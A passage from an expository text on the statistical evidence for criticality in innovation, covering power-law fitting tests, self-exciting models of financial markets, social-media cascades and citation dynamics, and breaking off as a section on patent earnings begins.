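Researchers often support a claim of criticality with a log-log plot, on which equal steps along either axis multiply the value by the same factor. A power law appears as a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. Vilfredo Pareto used this method on wealth in the late nineteenth century, and Steel and colleagues used a version of it on their simulated inventions. But a straight line is weak evidence for a power law, which is itself weak evidence for a critical point. Better tests examine how long cascades last, how they rise and fall, and which events triggered which.

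### Why a straight line proves little

Many curves look straight on logarithmic axes. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values above a minimum of 15 from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight.

Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a straight line through the histogram gave 1.5. The stated error was only 0.1, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* says such fits can be "grossly erroneous" and that biased data collection can also affect whether data appear to follow a power law.

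### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps. The first is to estimate where the power law begins and how steep it is. For any lower bound s_min, the best estimate of the exponent τ is

τ = 1 + n / Σ ln(s_i / s_min),

where *n* is the number of cascades at or above the bound and s_i are their sizes. For whole numbers, subtracting ½ from s_min makes the estimate more accurate. Five cascades of 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 events, with a lower bound of 10, give τ = 2.3. The standard error is about (τ − 1)/√n, which is 0.6 for five cascades and 0.04 for a thousand.

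To choose the lower bound, a computer fits an exponent to the data above each candidate and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. It keeps the candidate with the smallest gap. A bound that is too low includes sizes that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high discards usable data. In tests by Clauset and colleagues, the method worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the bound.

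The second step checks whether the fit is plausible. It generates about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the bound and resemble the real data below it, then refits each one and measures the gap again. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share is 0.1 or less. A higher value means the data are consistent with a power law, but with only 100 observations, even samples drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed.

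The third step compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. For each alternative, the test calculates how probable the observed data would be under that distribution and under the power law, then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it isn't, the data are not enough to tell which distribution fits better.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, including wars, blackouts and book sales. Seventeen passed the second step. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*, clearly fitted a power law better than the main alternatives. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and those did not fit a power law either.

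A near-critical system may fail the test for a pure power law. If *m* is 0.9, the cutoff is near 190 events, and a large sample will show the tail bending downwards. It would then be correct to reject the pure power law, but this wouldn't show that the system was far from critical. The alternatives tested should therefore include a power law with an exponential cutoff, which fitted clearly better than a pure power law in almost a dozen of the 24 data sets.

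### Heavy tails without a critical point

Even a perfect fit identifies only a distribution, and very different processes can produce the same one. Four of them are especially likely in research and technology:

| Process | How it creates a heavy tail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Success attracts further success | Programmers choose a software library because many others already use it |
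| Multiplicative growth | Many independent percentage gains compound | Better materials, design and fuel each multiply an engine's efficiency |
| Mixture of unlike processes | One data set combines fields with different typical sizes | A patent database covers both toys and medicines |
| Shared outside shocks | One outside event sets off many units at once | A pandemic leads thousands of laboratories to start vaccine projects |

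Multiplicative growth typically produces a lognormal, so a good enough sample might distinguish it from a power law. A mixture can be harder to detect. Suppose cascade sizes within each field follow an exponential, which has no heavy tail, but the average size differs between fields. For one particular spread of averages, the combined data follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, the same as a critical branching process. Analysing each field separately would reveal the mixture, because the heavy tail would disappear.

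Shared shocks can make unconnected events look like a cascade. If thousands of laboratories start vaccine projects in the same month, their papers will appear close together even if no laboratory influenced another. Splitting the data by field would not help, because the shock could affect everyone in a field.

### Linked exponents and a shared shape

Duration is a second measurement of each cascade. In a critical branching process, where sizes have an exponent of 3/2, the chance of surviving *n* generations is close to 2/n. The chance of ending at generation *n* therefore falls as 1/n², so durations have an exponent of 2. Physicists call 3/2 and 2 the mean-field values of these exponents.

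The two exponents also determine how size grows with duration. Let τ be the exponent for size and α the exponent for duration, and suppose that a cascade of duration *T* typically has a size proportional to T^γ. The share of cascades that last longer than *T* falls as T^−(α−1). It must equal the share that are larger than the corresponding size, which falls as T^−γ(τ−1). Therefore

γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

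If the exponents are 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, γ is 2, so doubling the duration should quadruple the average size. Researchers can measure γ directly and compare it with this prediction.

Exponents that agree with the formula do not prove criticality, because the formula holds whenever size and duration are closely linked and both follow power laws. Suppose research projects each produce one paper a year and their lifetimes happen to follow a power law. Each project's size in papers then equals its duration in years, so the two exponents are the same and γ is 1, as the formula requires, even though no project triggered another. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* reports similar regularities in networks away from any critical point. The test is more convincing when a specific model predicted the exponents in advance.

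A more detailed test compares how activity changes over the course of cascades of different durations. Researchers average the activity at each generation across all cascades that lasted, say, 20 generations, and do the same for those that lasted 40. They then stretch both curves to the same width and divide the height of each by T^(γ−1). In a critical system, the two curves should coincide. For a critical branching process, both are close to an upside-down parabola, and the 40-generation curve peaks twice as high as the 20-generation curve before rescaling.

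Well below the critical point, the curves do not coincide. Unusually long cascades there stay at a low, fairly constant level, so longer cascades have flatter curves. An outside shock often produces a sudden jump followed by a slow decline.

### Counting who triggered whom

The most direct test is to measure *m* by dividing the number of offspring by the number of possible parents. The count has to include cascades that are still active because, by duality, finished cascades alone cannot show which side of the critical point a system is on. The test also needs many events. Even with a perfect record of who triggered whom, the random error in *m* is about √(m/N) for *N* parents. Showing that *m* is above 1 at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 300 parents if the true value were 1.1, and about 27,000 if it were 1.01.

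Dividing each period's activity by that of the period before is not a reliable way to estimate the branching number. Bessone and Plantec (2026), in *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents*, calculated such a ratio for simulated agents that signal to one another with lights, and warned against reading it as the branching number. If a burst has 1, 5, 20, 9 and 2 events in successive periods, the last four periods contain 36 events and the first four contain 35, which gives a ratio of 1.03. Any large burst would give a similar ratio, because the two sums differ only in the first and last periods.

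When no record of the links exists, researchers usually infer them from timing. They use a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, in which the rate of events at time *t* is

rate(t) = μ + m Σ h(t − t_i).

Here μ is the background rate at which seeds arrive, t_i are the times of earlier events, and *h* describes how an event's influence is spread over time. Suppose that when a new event occurs, the background contributes 1 event per day to the rate, an earlier event A contributes 2, and another earlier event B contributes 1. The new event has a 25% chance of being a seed, a 50% chance of being A's offspring and a 25% chance of being B's. The computer adds up these fractions, updates μ and *m*, and repeats until the values settle.

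Recent parents need a correction because some of their offspring have not appeared yet. If influence fades exponentially with an average delay of five years, a five-year-old paper has produced 63% of its expected offspring, and a one-year-old paper only 18%. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, weights each parent by this percentage, so the estimate of *m* can exceed 1. Another common method uses the share of events that earlier events triggered. This share equals *m* only in a steady subcritical system and can never exceed 1, so it could not reveal a runaway cascade.

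### The dispute over financial markets

Estimates based on timing can be badly wrong even with millions of precisely dated events, as in financial markets. In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied a self-exciting model to price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They found that *m* had risen since 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8, and attributed the rise to automated trading.

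*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) analysed the same market and found that *m* had stayed near 1 from 1998 to 2011. The earlier study had assumed that the influence of a price change fades exponentially, and had fitted the model to 30-minute periods. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and let influence fade as a power law, so that a price change could trigger others weeks later. To explain the disagreement, they simulated a critical market in which reactions became faster over the years. The earlier method missed the slow reactions, so it wrongly found the simulated market subcritical, with a rising *m*.

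Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the new method erred in the opposite direction, overestimating *m*. For each trading day, they generated as many events at random times as there had been real price changes, so that no event triggered another. They then joined the days into two-month records, as Hardiman and colleagues had done. The true *m* was zero, but the fitted value stayed around 1 for almost all of 1998 to 2012.

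This error arises because the model's background rate is constant, so events that cluster on busy days can only be attributed to triggering. Filimonov and Sornette found that modest changes in the background rate can cause the error. When they joined two simulated records that both had a true *m* of 0.5 but background rates 40% apart, the fitted *m* was 0.9. With a 60% difference, it was 1. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect the problem.

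Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual daily pattern of trading, which is busiest near the opening and the close. But they used the same average pattern for every day, and trading often departs from it. On 18 September 2007, trading surged when the American central bank announced an interest rate of 4.75% instead of the 5% investors had expected. Filimonov and Sornette point out that the method would count much of this surge as the market triggering itself.

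The reply shows that the fitted value near 1 is not good evidence of criticality, since the same method also gives a value near 1 when there is no triggering. The true value still may not have been well below 1, because short periods miss slow reactions. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) accepts both criticisms. It advises against using a single exponential and warns that models with long memories have other biases over long periods.

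A later method by Hardiman and Bouchaud made no assumption about how influence fades. According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), it again gave a value near 1. The method counts events in long windows and compares the variance of the counts with their mean. With a constant background rate, the ratio of variance to mean is 1/(1 − *m*)². But a drifting background also raises the variance. If windows contain 10,000 independent events on average and the background rate varies between windows with a standard deviation of 10%, the ratio is 101, which implies an *m* of 0.9 even though no event triggers another. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which uses the same approach, cautions that the economic cycle could distort its estimate in this way.

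One remedy is to use a model that lets the background rate vary, such as the one developed in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017). *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reviews the dispute and reports that later market studies with a varying background rejected criticality. It adds that assuming a constant background had led to the same false conclusion of criticality for earthquakes.

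Even this remedy has limits, because slow triggering and slow changes in the background can look alike. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds that a flexible model can substitute one for the other and fit almost as well. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, similarly finds that for eight American stocks the total *m* depended on how finely the background could vary, but the amount of triggering within one second did not. Lee therefore reports triggering over a fixed period instead of a total.

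Lee also found that the measured amount of triggering depended on how an event was defined. The official feed combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges, which arrive with different delays, so it often recorded one price move as two changes less than a millisecond apart. The model treated the second change as triggered by the first. As a result, the raw data appeared to contain about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data. Patent records could show false triggering in the same way if a company files one invention in several countries and a researcher counts each filing as a new event.

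Innovation data are harder to analyse than market data in most of these respects. An invention may take years or decades to lead to another, and funding, patent law and the number of researchers change over similar periods. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of earlier inventions from the effects of these changes by timing alone, although citations and inventors' accounts provide some independent evidence of links between inventions.

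### A runaway that looks like a critical system

Assuming a constant *m* can also make a process with a temporary runaway look close to critical. In simulations by Sornette, *m* was 0.65 except during one episode, when it was 1.35. The episode lasted eight times the average delay between an event and its offspring. The true average of *m* over time was 0.79, but fitting a model with constant *m* typically gave 0.96. In 86% of the simulated records, the fit could not rule out an *m* of exactly 1.

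These records would have looked steadily near-critical, but the system was never close to the critical point for long. It went from well below that point to well above it, then back to well below.

Sornette's alternative lets *m* change during the record and includes a temporary surge in the background rate as a competing explanation. It falsely detected a runaway in less than 1% of simulations that had a surge but no runaway. Sornette also tested the method on the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. With *m* held constant, the outbreak appeared to remain supercritical. When *m* could vary, the estimates were about 3.9 for one group of hospital infections and below 1 for people infected from 28 May onwards, before new cases peaked. Contact tracers' records of who infected whom agreed with this result.

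The method works less well when the average delay is unknown. The data may then show fairly clearly that *m* rose above 1, but not by how much. If triggering makes activity grow by 10% a year, *m* is 1.1 for an average delay of one year and 1.5 for a delay of five years.

### Hashtags on six platforms

The spread of information online is one of the better-supported cases of near-critical behavior among people. In *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2022) studied 905 million posts and other events from Twitter, Telegram, Weibo, Parler, Stack Overflow and Delicious. They grouped events by hashtag or a similar label and counted a run of events as one avalanche if no gap between consecutive events exceeded a platform-specific limit, which ranged from about 25 minutes on Twitter to more than eight hours on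 Telegram.

After rescaling, the distributions of avalanche size and duration were nearly identical on all six platforms. This is stronger evidence than a power law on any one of them, since the platforms work in different ways and have different users. Notarmuzi and colleagues then compared the exponents with two models that make different predictions at the critical point:

| | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth of size with duration |
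|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random-field Ising model | 9/4 | 7/2 | 2 |

In a branching process, contact with one active person can be enough to make someone else active. In the random-field Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, each person has a different threshold and joins in when the combined pressure from others and from public events reaches it. The last column is the same for both models, so we cannot use the relation between size and duration to distinguish them.

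The size exponents were close to 9/4, which favours the threshold model. The duration exponents did not match 7/2, but simulations of the same model at a realistic size showed a similar discrepancy. Among individual hashtags, about half fit each model better. Popular hashtags about music and television tended to fit the branching process, while those about political controversies tended to fit the threshold model.

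Most of the individual series were not especially close to critical. Nearly 20% were within 5% of the critical point, and this minority had large avalanches and contained 53% of all events. A margin of 5% is also fairly wide, since the cutoff in avalanche size for a branching process with *m* = 0.95 is only about 780 events.

Notarmuzi and colleagues adjusted the data to keep the overall rate of events roughly constant, which reduces the problem of a drifting background. But they defined avalanches by gaps in time and did not trace who had influenced whom, so one news story could still prompt many independent posts that look like an avalanche. The threshold model includes outside pressure of this kind. The results are good evidence that the platforms share critical statistics, but weaker evidence that each post triggers about one more. Notarmuzi and colleagues also leave open what would bring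 such different platforms near a critical point.

Their method would be hard to apply to a busy research field. New papers appear every day, so there may be no quiet gaps between cascades.

### A checklist for innovation data

1. Make sure the data give the sizes of cascades, not of single events.
2. Look for about 1,000 or more observations in the tail, and compare the power law with a lognormal and with a power law that has a cutoff.
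3. Repeat the analysis within single fields and periods, in case combining them created the tail.
4. Check whether sizes, durations and average shapes all fit the same critical model.
5. Trace links with evidence other than timing, count each invention once, and include unfinished cascades.
6. Apply the same method to simulated events that have the real yearly totals but no triggering. If it gives an *m* near 1, the same result from the real data is not evidence of criticality.
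7. State the period over which *m* counts offspring, since a longer period can give a higher value.
8. Before accepting self-organization, look for evidence that *m* returns towards 1 after something disturbs it, such as a large change in funding.

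## Evidence from citations between scientific papers

Scientific papers list the earlier work they draw on, so researchers can trace links between them without relying on timing alone. But a reference shows only that the authors knew of an earlier paper, or had seen it in someone else's list. They may have needed its results, or cited it as background, out of courtesy or to disagree with it. A citation cascade therefore measures how attention to a paper, and use of it, spread among other researchers, not how one discovery makes another possible.

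The branching number *m* depends heavily on what counts as an event. If each paper is an event and its offspring are all the papers that cite it, *m* is the average number of citations a paper receives. A typical paper has 20 to 40 references, so in a literature of constant size *m* is also 20 to 40. If a paper with 30 references instead counts as a thirtieth of an offspring for each paper it cites, *m* is 1 when the literature stays the same size and above 1 when it grows, whatever the papers contain. Neither value is evidence about criticality, because both follow from the number of references that authors write.

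Most models of citation use a narrower definition, in which every event is a citation of the same paper. One citation triggers another when a later author finds the paper in the first citer's reference list and cites it too. A paper's citation count is then the total size of the cascades started by authors who found it some other way.

The count does not measure how long those cascades were. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) sorts the papers that cite a given work into layers. Papers in the first layer cite the work but none of its other citers, papers in the second cite a paper in the first, and so on. Some works have many layers because later papers build on earlier citers, while others collect citations from papers that rarely cite one another. Two works with a thousand citations each could therefore have set off cascades of different lengths.

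### How unevenly citations fall

According to *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price first suggested that the citation counts of highly cited papers follow a power law. Price also proposed cumulative advantage, the rich-get-richer process, as the mechanism.

Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* examined 783,339 papers published in 1981 and the citations they had received by June 1997. About 47% had no citations and 81% had ten or fewer, while 64 papers had more than 1,000 and the most cited had about 8,900. The tail looked like a power law with an exponent near 3, but no single function fitted the whole range. Citations are similarly uneven in newer collections. In *StatCite* (2026), which covers statistics and data science, a fifth of the papers received about 80% of the citations. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study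 of a Brazilian AI conference, half the papers have at most two citations and the top 1% have 27% of all citations.

An exponent of 3 is very different from the 3/2 of a critical branching process. In Redner's data, papers with more than 1,000 citations were 33 times rarer than papers with more than 200, but they would be only 2.2 times rarer if the exponent were 3/2.

Brzezinski used the methods of Clauset and colleagues to test whether citation counts follow a power law, using 2.2 million articles published between 1998 and 2002. The tests rejected a power law in 13 of 27 fields, including computer science, mathematics and economics. In the other 14, the exponent was between 3.2 and 4.7, and the tests usually could not distinguish a power law from most of the alternative distributions. A pure power law was the best model only for physics and astronomy. Even where a power law was plausible,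 it usually covered less than 1% of a field's papers. However, Brzezinski counted citations over only five years, and the tail of the distribution becomes heavier as papers age.

### One curve for many fields

Papers are cited much more often in some fields than in others. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. When they divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year, 14 fields had nearly the same distribution. It was close to a lognormal in which the logarithm of the rescaled count has a variance of 1.3. Under that lognormal, half of all papers have less than about 52% of the average for their field and year, and about one in 200 has more than ten times the average.

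*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and found that many fields fit the common curve but quite a few do not. According to *Science of science* (2022), Radicchi and Castellano later made the distributions of nearly all fields match by also raising each rescaled count to a power specific to its field. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014) reports a broad consensus that most of the distribution is lognormal but the tail follows a power law. The economist Robin Hanson has used such citation curves to argue about the likely size of advances in AI.

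The shared citation curve points away from criticality, although a shared curve can be a sign of it, as it was for hashtags. The citation curve is lognormal over most of its range, whereas cascade sizes at a critical point follow a power law. The shared shape also suggests that fields do not differ mainly in *m*. In a simple branching process, the cutoff grows as the square of the mean, so if one field's mean citation count were seven times another's, its tail would extend seven times further relative to its mean. Developmental biology averaged 39 citations per paper and aerospace engineering 6, yet their fitted variances were almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.4.

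### Copied references

Authors who find papers in other people's reference lists may also copy the mistakes there. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, looked for repeated misprints in citations of twelve famous physics papers, three of them on self-organized criticality. One of the twelve had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of these misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. About three-quarters of the misprinted citations therefore repeated an earlier error. Across the twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that authors copied 70–90% of citations.

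They take this as evidence that most people who cited the paper had not read it. A repeated misprint doesn't prove that, since someone could read a paper and still copy the citation from another paper's reference list. A cascade requires only that one citation led to the next, whether or not the person citing had read the paper.

In the first model, each author picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. About one paper in 420 ends up with more than 500 citations, which matches the journal *Physical Review D*, where 44 of about 18,500 papers did. All papers in the model have equal merit, so chance and copying alone can produce highly cited papers. But the model also makes the oldest papers the most cited, and it gives papers of the same age an exponential distribution of citations, which real papers do not have.

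### Copying as a branching process

The later model, from *A mathematical theory of citing*, corrects this by having authors copy only from papers published in the previous year. Each of last year's citations can now trigger new ones this year, and a paper that receives no citations for a year is forgotten. If *a* is the share of references that go to papers from the previous year, and *g* is the yearly growth in the total number of references, the branching number is

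m = (1 − a)(1 + g).

Because *a* is only about a tenth, *m* is near 1. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that growth of 5% a year raises *m* from 0.9 to 0.945 and raises the cutoff from about 200 citations to about 660.

By the same formula, *m* passes 1 if references grow by more than 11% a year. A young, popular field could grow that fast, although its researchers would probably also cite more new papers, which lowers *m*. Even with *m* above 1, no paper would come to dominate the field. Citations of an average paper would grow at most as fast as the literature. If any references went to new papers, they would grow more slowly, and the paper's share of all citations would shrink.

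To extend the range further, Simkin and Roychowdhury gave each paper a fitness, the chance that an author who considers the paper will cite it. They spread fitness evenly between 0 and 1. Fitter papers have a higher *m*, but they also compete with one another for space in reference lists. As they fill more of it, the average fitness of a reference rises and each paper becomes less likely to gain further citations. In a literature of constant size, this competition keeps the fittest papers just below the critical point, with an *m* of about 0.998 and a cutoff near 300,000 citations. A paper with a fitness of 0.1 has an *m* of only about 0.1.

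Fitness also changes the exponent from 3/2 to 2. Only papers with an *m* very close to 1 can reach a large count *n*, and the share of papers close enough falls as 1/√n, which adds 1/2 to the exponent. Simulations with 5% growth closely matched the citations of *Physical Review D* papers from 1975. However, Simkin and Roychowdhury call the even spread of fitness arbitrary, and the exponent can be larger if the fittest papers are rarer. The exponent therefore depends partly on the assumed spread of fitness and does not test branching alone.

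They connect the model to self-organized criticality because the same mathematics describes displaced grains in a sandpile and copied citations. Identical grains can have different effects, and similarly one paper can go unnoticed while another of equal merit becomes famous. They joke that the theory can explain why papers about self-organized criticality are cited so often.

This connection between two branching processes does not show that citation tunes itself to *m* = 1. In the sandpile, avalanches remove grains until *m* returns to 1. In the basic copying model, *m* depends on how many new papers authors cite and how fast the literature grows, and neither changes with the size of past cascades. Competition between papers of different fitness is closer to self-tuning, but it acts on the fittest papers and leaves the average at 0.9.

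### The history of 40,195 physics papers

The most detailed measurements come from Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process*. They followed all 40,195 original research papers published in 82 leading physics journals in 1984. For each year, they grouped the papers by the number of citations received so far, *k*, and measured how many more citations each paper received the next year.

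Under simple cumulative advantage, a paper with twice as many citations gains new ones twice as fast. In these data, the rate was at first proportional to a paper's citation count *k*, but as the papers aged it became proportional to about k^1.25. Redner, in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, had found growth consistent with the simple proportional rule. Golosovsky and Solomon argue that earlier studies had to measure the rate indirectly because their samples were small or mixed.

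The total so far was not the only thing that mattered. Papers with the same total had very different prospects depending on how many citations they had received in the past year. Golosovsky and Solomon therefore used a self-exciting equation with two terms:

expected citations next year = (1 − c) A(t) (k + k₀)^α + c × (citations in the past year)

Here *t* is the paper's age, k₀ is about 1 and α is the exponent that rises to 1.25. A(t) is an ageing factor that falls roughly as the square of age. The weight *c* measures how strongly one year's citations predict the next year's, and it is close to

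c = (k + 3)/(k + 60).

The first term represents interest that fades with age, and the second carries recent interest forward. The weight *c* is 19% for a paper with 10 citations, 50% for one with 54, and 95% for one with 1,000, which is why the behavior changes gradually at about 50 to 70 citations. Roughly 90% of papers never reached that range and had stopped collecting citations after 10 to 15 years, while the others continued to receive them.

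Small differences in early citations do not explain which papers continued to be cited. In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012), Golosovsky and Solomon picked out the 89 papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, one of them had 40 citations and another, which introduced a method for modelling atoms in metals, had 2,254.

The same study also compared how well a power law and a lognormal fitted the citation counts of 418,438 physics papers published from 1980 to 1989. The lognormal failed above 400 citations. A power law with an exponent of 3.15 fitted 99.955% of the papers, but the 190 papers with more than 1,000 citations had even more citations than it predicted, much like the largest avalanches in the sandpile with facilitation.

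### Papers that pass the critical point

The two-term equation describes the pattern but not how authors find the papers they cite. To find out, in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2014) studied 37 papers from one year of *Physical Review B* and the papers that cited them. They called a citation indirect if the citing paper also cited another paper that cited the same work, and direct otherwise.

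An author was far more likely to cite a work that several of their other sources cited. With two such sources, the probability was about four times as high as with one, and with three it was about nine times as high. Highly cited papers benefit most, because their citers often cite one another. The expected citation rate is then

λ(t) = η d(t) + Σ P(k) e^(−γ(t−τ)) N(t − τ) n(τ).

The first term gives the direct citations, where η is the paper's fitness and d(t) peaks within a few years of publication and then declines. In the second term, n(τ) is the number of citations received in an earlier year τ, and *N* is the number of papers that cite each of those citing papers after a given delay. P(k) is the chance that one of these *N* papers also cites the original work, and γ is the rate at which that chance declines.

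The branching number of a paper's citations is therefore the number of papers that cite each citing paper, multiplied by the chance of copying. In *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free*, Golosovsky (2017) estimated that this chance, before any fading, was 25% for a paper with one citation, 66% at 100 citations and 87% at 1,000. The branching number rises with this chance, from below 1 for ordinary papers to above 1 for those Golosovsky calls runaways, whose citations each lead to more than one new citation on average.

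A paper's citation lifetime shows where that change happens. This is the time over which its count approaches a final level, and it grew with the number of citations until, above a threshold, there was no final level in sight after 25 years. The 2014 study put the threshold for physics at roughly 600 to 1,000 citations. Golosovsky's later estimates for papers from 1984 were:

| Field | Papers | Lifetime of a little-cited paper | Runaway threshold |
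|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 40,195 | 4.6 years | 760 citations |
| Economics | 3,043 | 9 years | 113 citations |
| Mathematics | 6,313 | 11.8 years | 55 citations |

In physics, the fitted formula gives a lifetime of about 15 years for a paper with 100 citations and more than 70 years for one with 500. Few papers are cited this often, but those that are receive a large share of citations. In the twenty-fifth year, 1% of the physics papers received 44% of the citations.

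For citations as a whole, *m* is well below 1. Golosovsky and Solomon estimate that about 65% of the references in a typical paper are indirect. In a steady subcritical system, *m* would equal this share. But references were growing by about 7% a year and most copying happens within a few years, so *m* would be higher, perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. At those values, the cutoff in cascade size is only a few dozen citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury's 0.9 is higher mainly because they count every reference to a paper more than a year old as copied. Even 0.65 may be too high, since some authors cite a classic paper without having found it in another paper's reference list.

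No single value of *m* near 1 describes this system. Most papers are clearly subcritical, a few are supercritical, and a paper becomes supercritical by accumulating citations. A large cascade of citations raises *m*, as a growing stock of ideas does in the models of recombination, whereas self-organized criticality requires large cascades to lower it. Ageing is the only strong force in these records that lowers *m* again. It ends the cascades of ordinary papers but had not ended those of the runaways after 25 years. Golosovsky and Solomon expect runaways to decline eventually too, once their content is common knowledge and nobody needs to cite them.

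The power law is temporary. Soon after publication, the distribution of citations was curved, and a lognormal fitted it as well as a power law with an exponent of 4 to 5. As the leading papers pulled away, the tail straightened and the exponent fell. In Golosovsky's simulations, the distribution resembled a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 from about 3 to 20 years after publication, and would bend upwards by 2033. Many studies count citations while the tail looks straight, so the power laws they find may reflect the timing of the count. Timing may also partly explain why Brzezinski's exponents, measured over five years, were so high.

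Persistent differences between papers could also explain some of these results. Golosovsky's thresholds depend on citation counts after 25 years, and a paper that remains useful for a long time will have a high count by then, even if its early citations didn't cause the later ones. The equation assumes that direct interest in every paper follows the same curve over time. If a method becomes more useful as computers improve, authors may keep discovering it independently, and the model would wrongly count some of that interest as copying, which is the same problem as the drifting background.

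Two results support the idea that past citations raise the chance of copying. When Golosovsky fixed this chance at 54% for all papers, the simulation matched the data for papers with fewer than 100 citations but failed badly for the rest. When the chance rose with past citations, and fitness was estimated from only the first few years, the simulation matched the distributions of later years without further adjustment. The researchers had also measured copying from reference lists, so they did not rely on timing alone, but they traced those links in detail for only a small number of papers, all from one physics journal.

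The same model offers an explanation for the curve that Radicchi and colleagues found. Golosovsky estimated that fitness was lognormal in physics, economics and mathematics, and that its logarithm had a standard deviation of about 1.1. This gives a variance of about 1.2, close to the 1.3 of the shared curve. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) finds that some of the model's parameters are the same in all three fields and others differ, which accounts for both the similarity between fields and the exceptions. If the model is right, much of the unevenness in citations exists before any cascade begins, because papers differ in how strongly they attract readers who find them directly. Golosovsky leaves open why fitness has this distribution.

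Researchers still disagree about how best to describe the distribution of citations across papers. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) notes that most studies favour either a shifted power law or a lognormal, and looks for a model that explains both the overall distribution and the varied citation histories of individual papers.

### Shifts between journals

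Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann, in *Discontinuities in Citation Relations among Journals*, make the most direct claim of self-organized criticality in science. They studied links between journals, rather than papers, from 1994 to 2016, during which their data grew from 5,765 to 11,487 journals. They measured each link by the number of times one journal cited another. They averaged these counts over three years and kept only links with more than ten citations in each of three successive averages, which left 844,476 links for 2016.

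Their measure of discontinuity comes from information theory. It asks whether the middle of three successive periods is such a good stepping stone that going from the first to the last through it takes less information than going directly. For a single link, the calculation reduces to

(p₂ − p₃) × log₂(p₂/p₁),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the link's shares of all citations in the three periods. A negative result counts as a discontinuity, or "critical transition". If a link's share goes from 1% to 2% to 4%, the result is −0.02 bits. If it goes from 1% to 2% and back to 1%, the result is +0.01 bits.

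The formula is negative whenever a share rises twice in a row or falls twice in a row, so a steady trend, such as the growth of a new journal, can count as a discontinuity. In an average year, 57% of links qualify. Because the three averages overlap, links that fluctuated at random from year to year would qualify about half the time.

Most of the changes were tiny. Leydesdorff and colleagues ranked them by size and plotted the 10,000 largest on logarithmic axes. The points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.7, and the fit was similarly good in every year they examined. They suggest that new papers act like grains of sand, which occasionally set off a local avalanche in the relations between journals.

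The evidence for this is weak. The paper judges the power law only by how close the points are to a straight line. It reports that a lognormal and a Weibull distribution (another skewed curve) fit equally well by the same standard, and it does not use a likelihood test to choose between the distributions. The 10,000 largest positive values also follow a power law, although by the paper's own definition these are not critical transitions. The slope of 0.7 comes from a plot of size against rank, so it corresponds to a size exponent of about 2.4 and is not directly comparable with the exponents of sandpile avalanches.

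A more basic problem is that each size in the plot belongs to a single link. An avalanche would be a set of changes in which one link's shift caused others to shift. The study includes no estimate of how many further changes each shift triggered, but it maps groups of journals whose links changed in the same period. For example, the focus around the journal *Renewable Energy* moved from biomass in 2010 to construction, pollution and electrical power in 2016. The map shows that a field can reorganize within a few years, but a new subsidy or a fall in the price of solar panels could change many of its links at once without any of them affecting the others.

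## Evidence from patents, inventions and performance records

Patents, lists of inventions and performance records are more direct evidence of innovation than citations, which show where researchers' attention went. Researchers have used these sources to study how unequal innovations are in size and whether they cluster in time. Either pattern can occur without the other. For example, inventions that arrive independently could still differ a thousandfold in value. A near-critical system would have both features, but so could a system in which no invention triggers another.

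### What inventions earn

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight data sets on the earnings of inventions and young technology companies. Two come from surveys and interviews about German patents applied for in 1977. The owners had all paid renewal fees, DM 16,075 in total, to keep these patents in force until 1995, so the two data sets exclude the least valuable patents.

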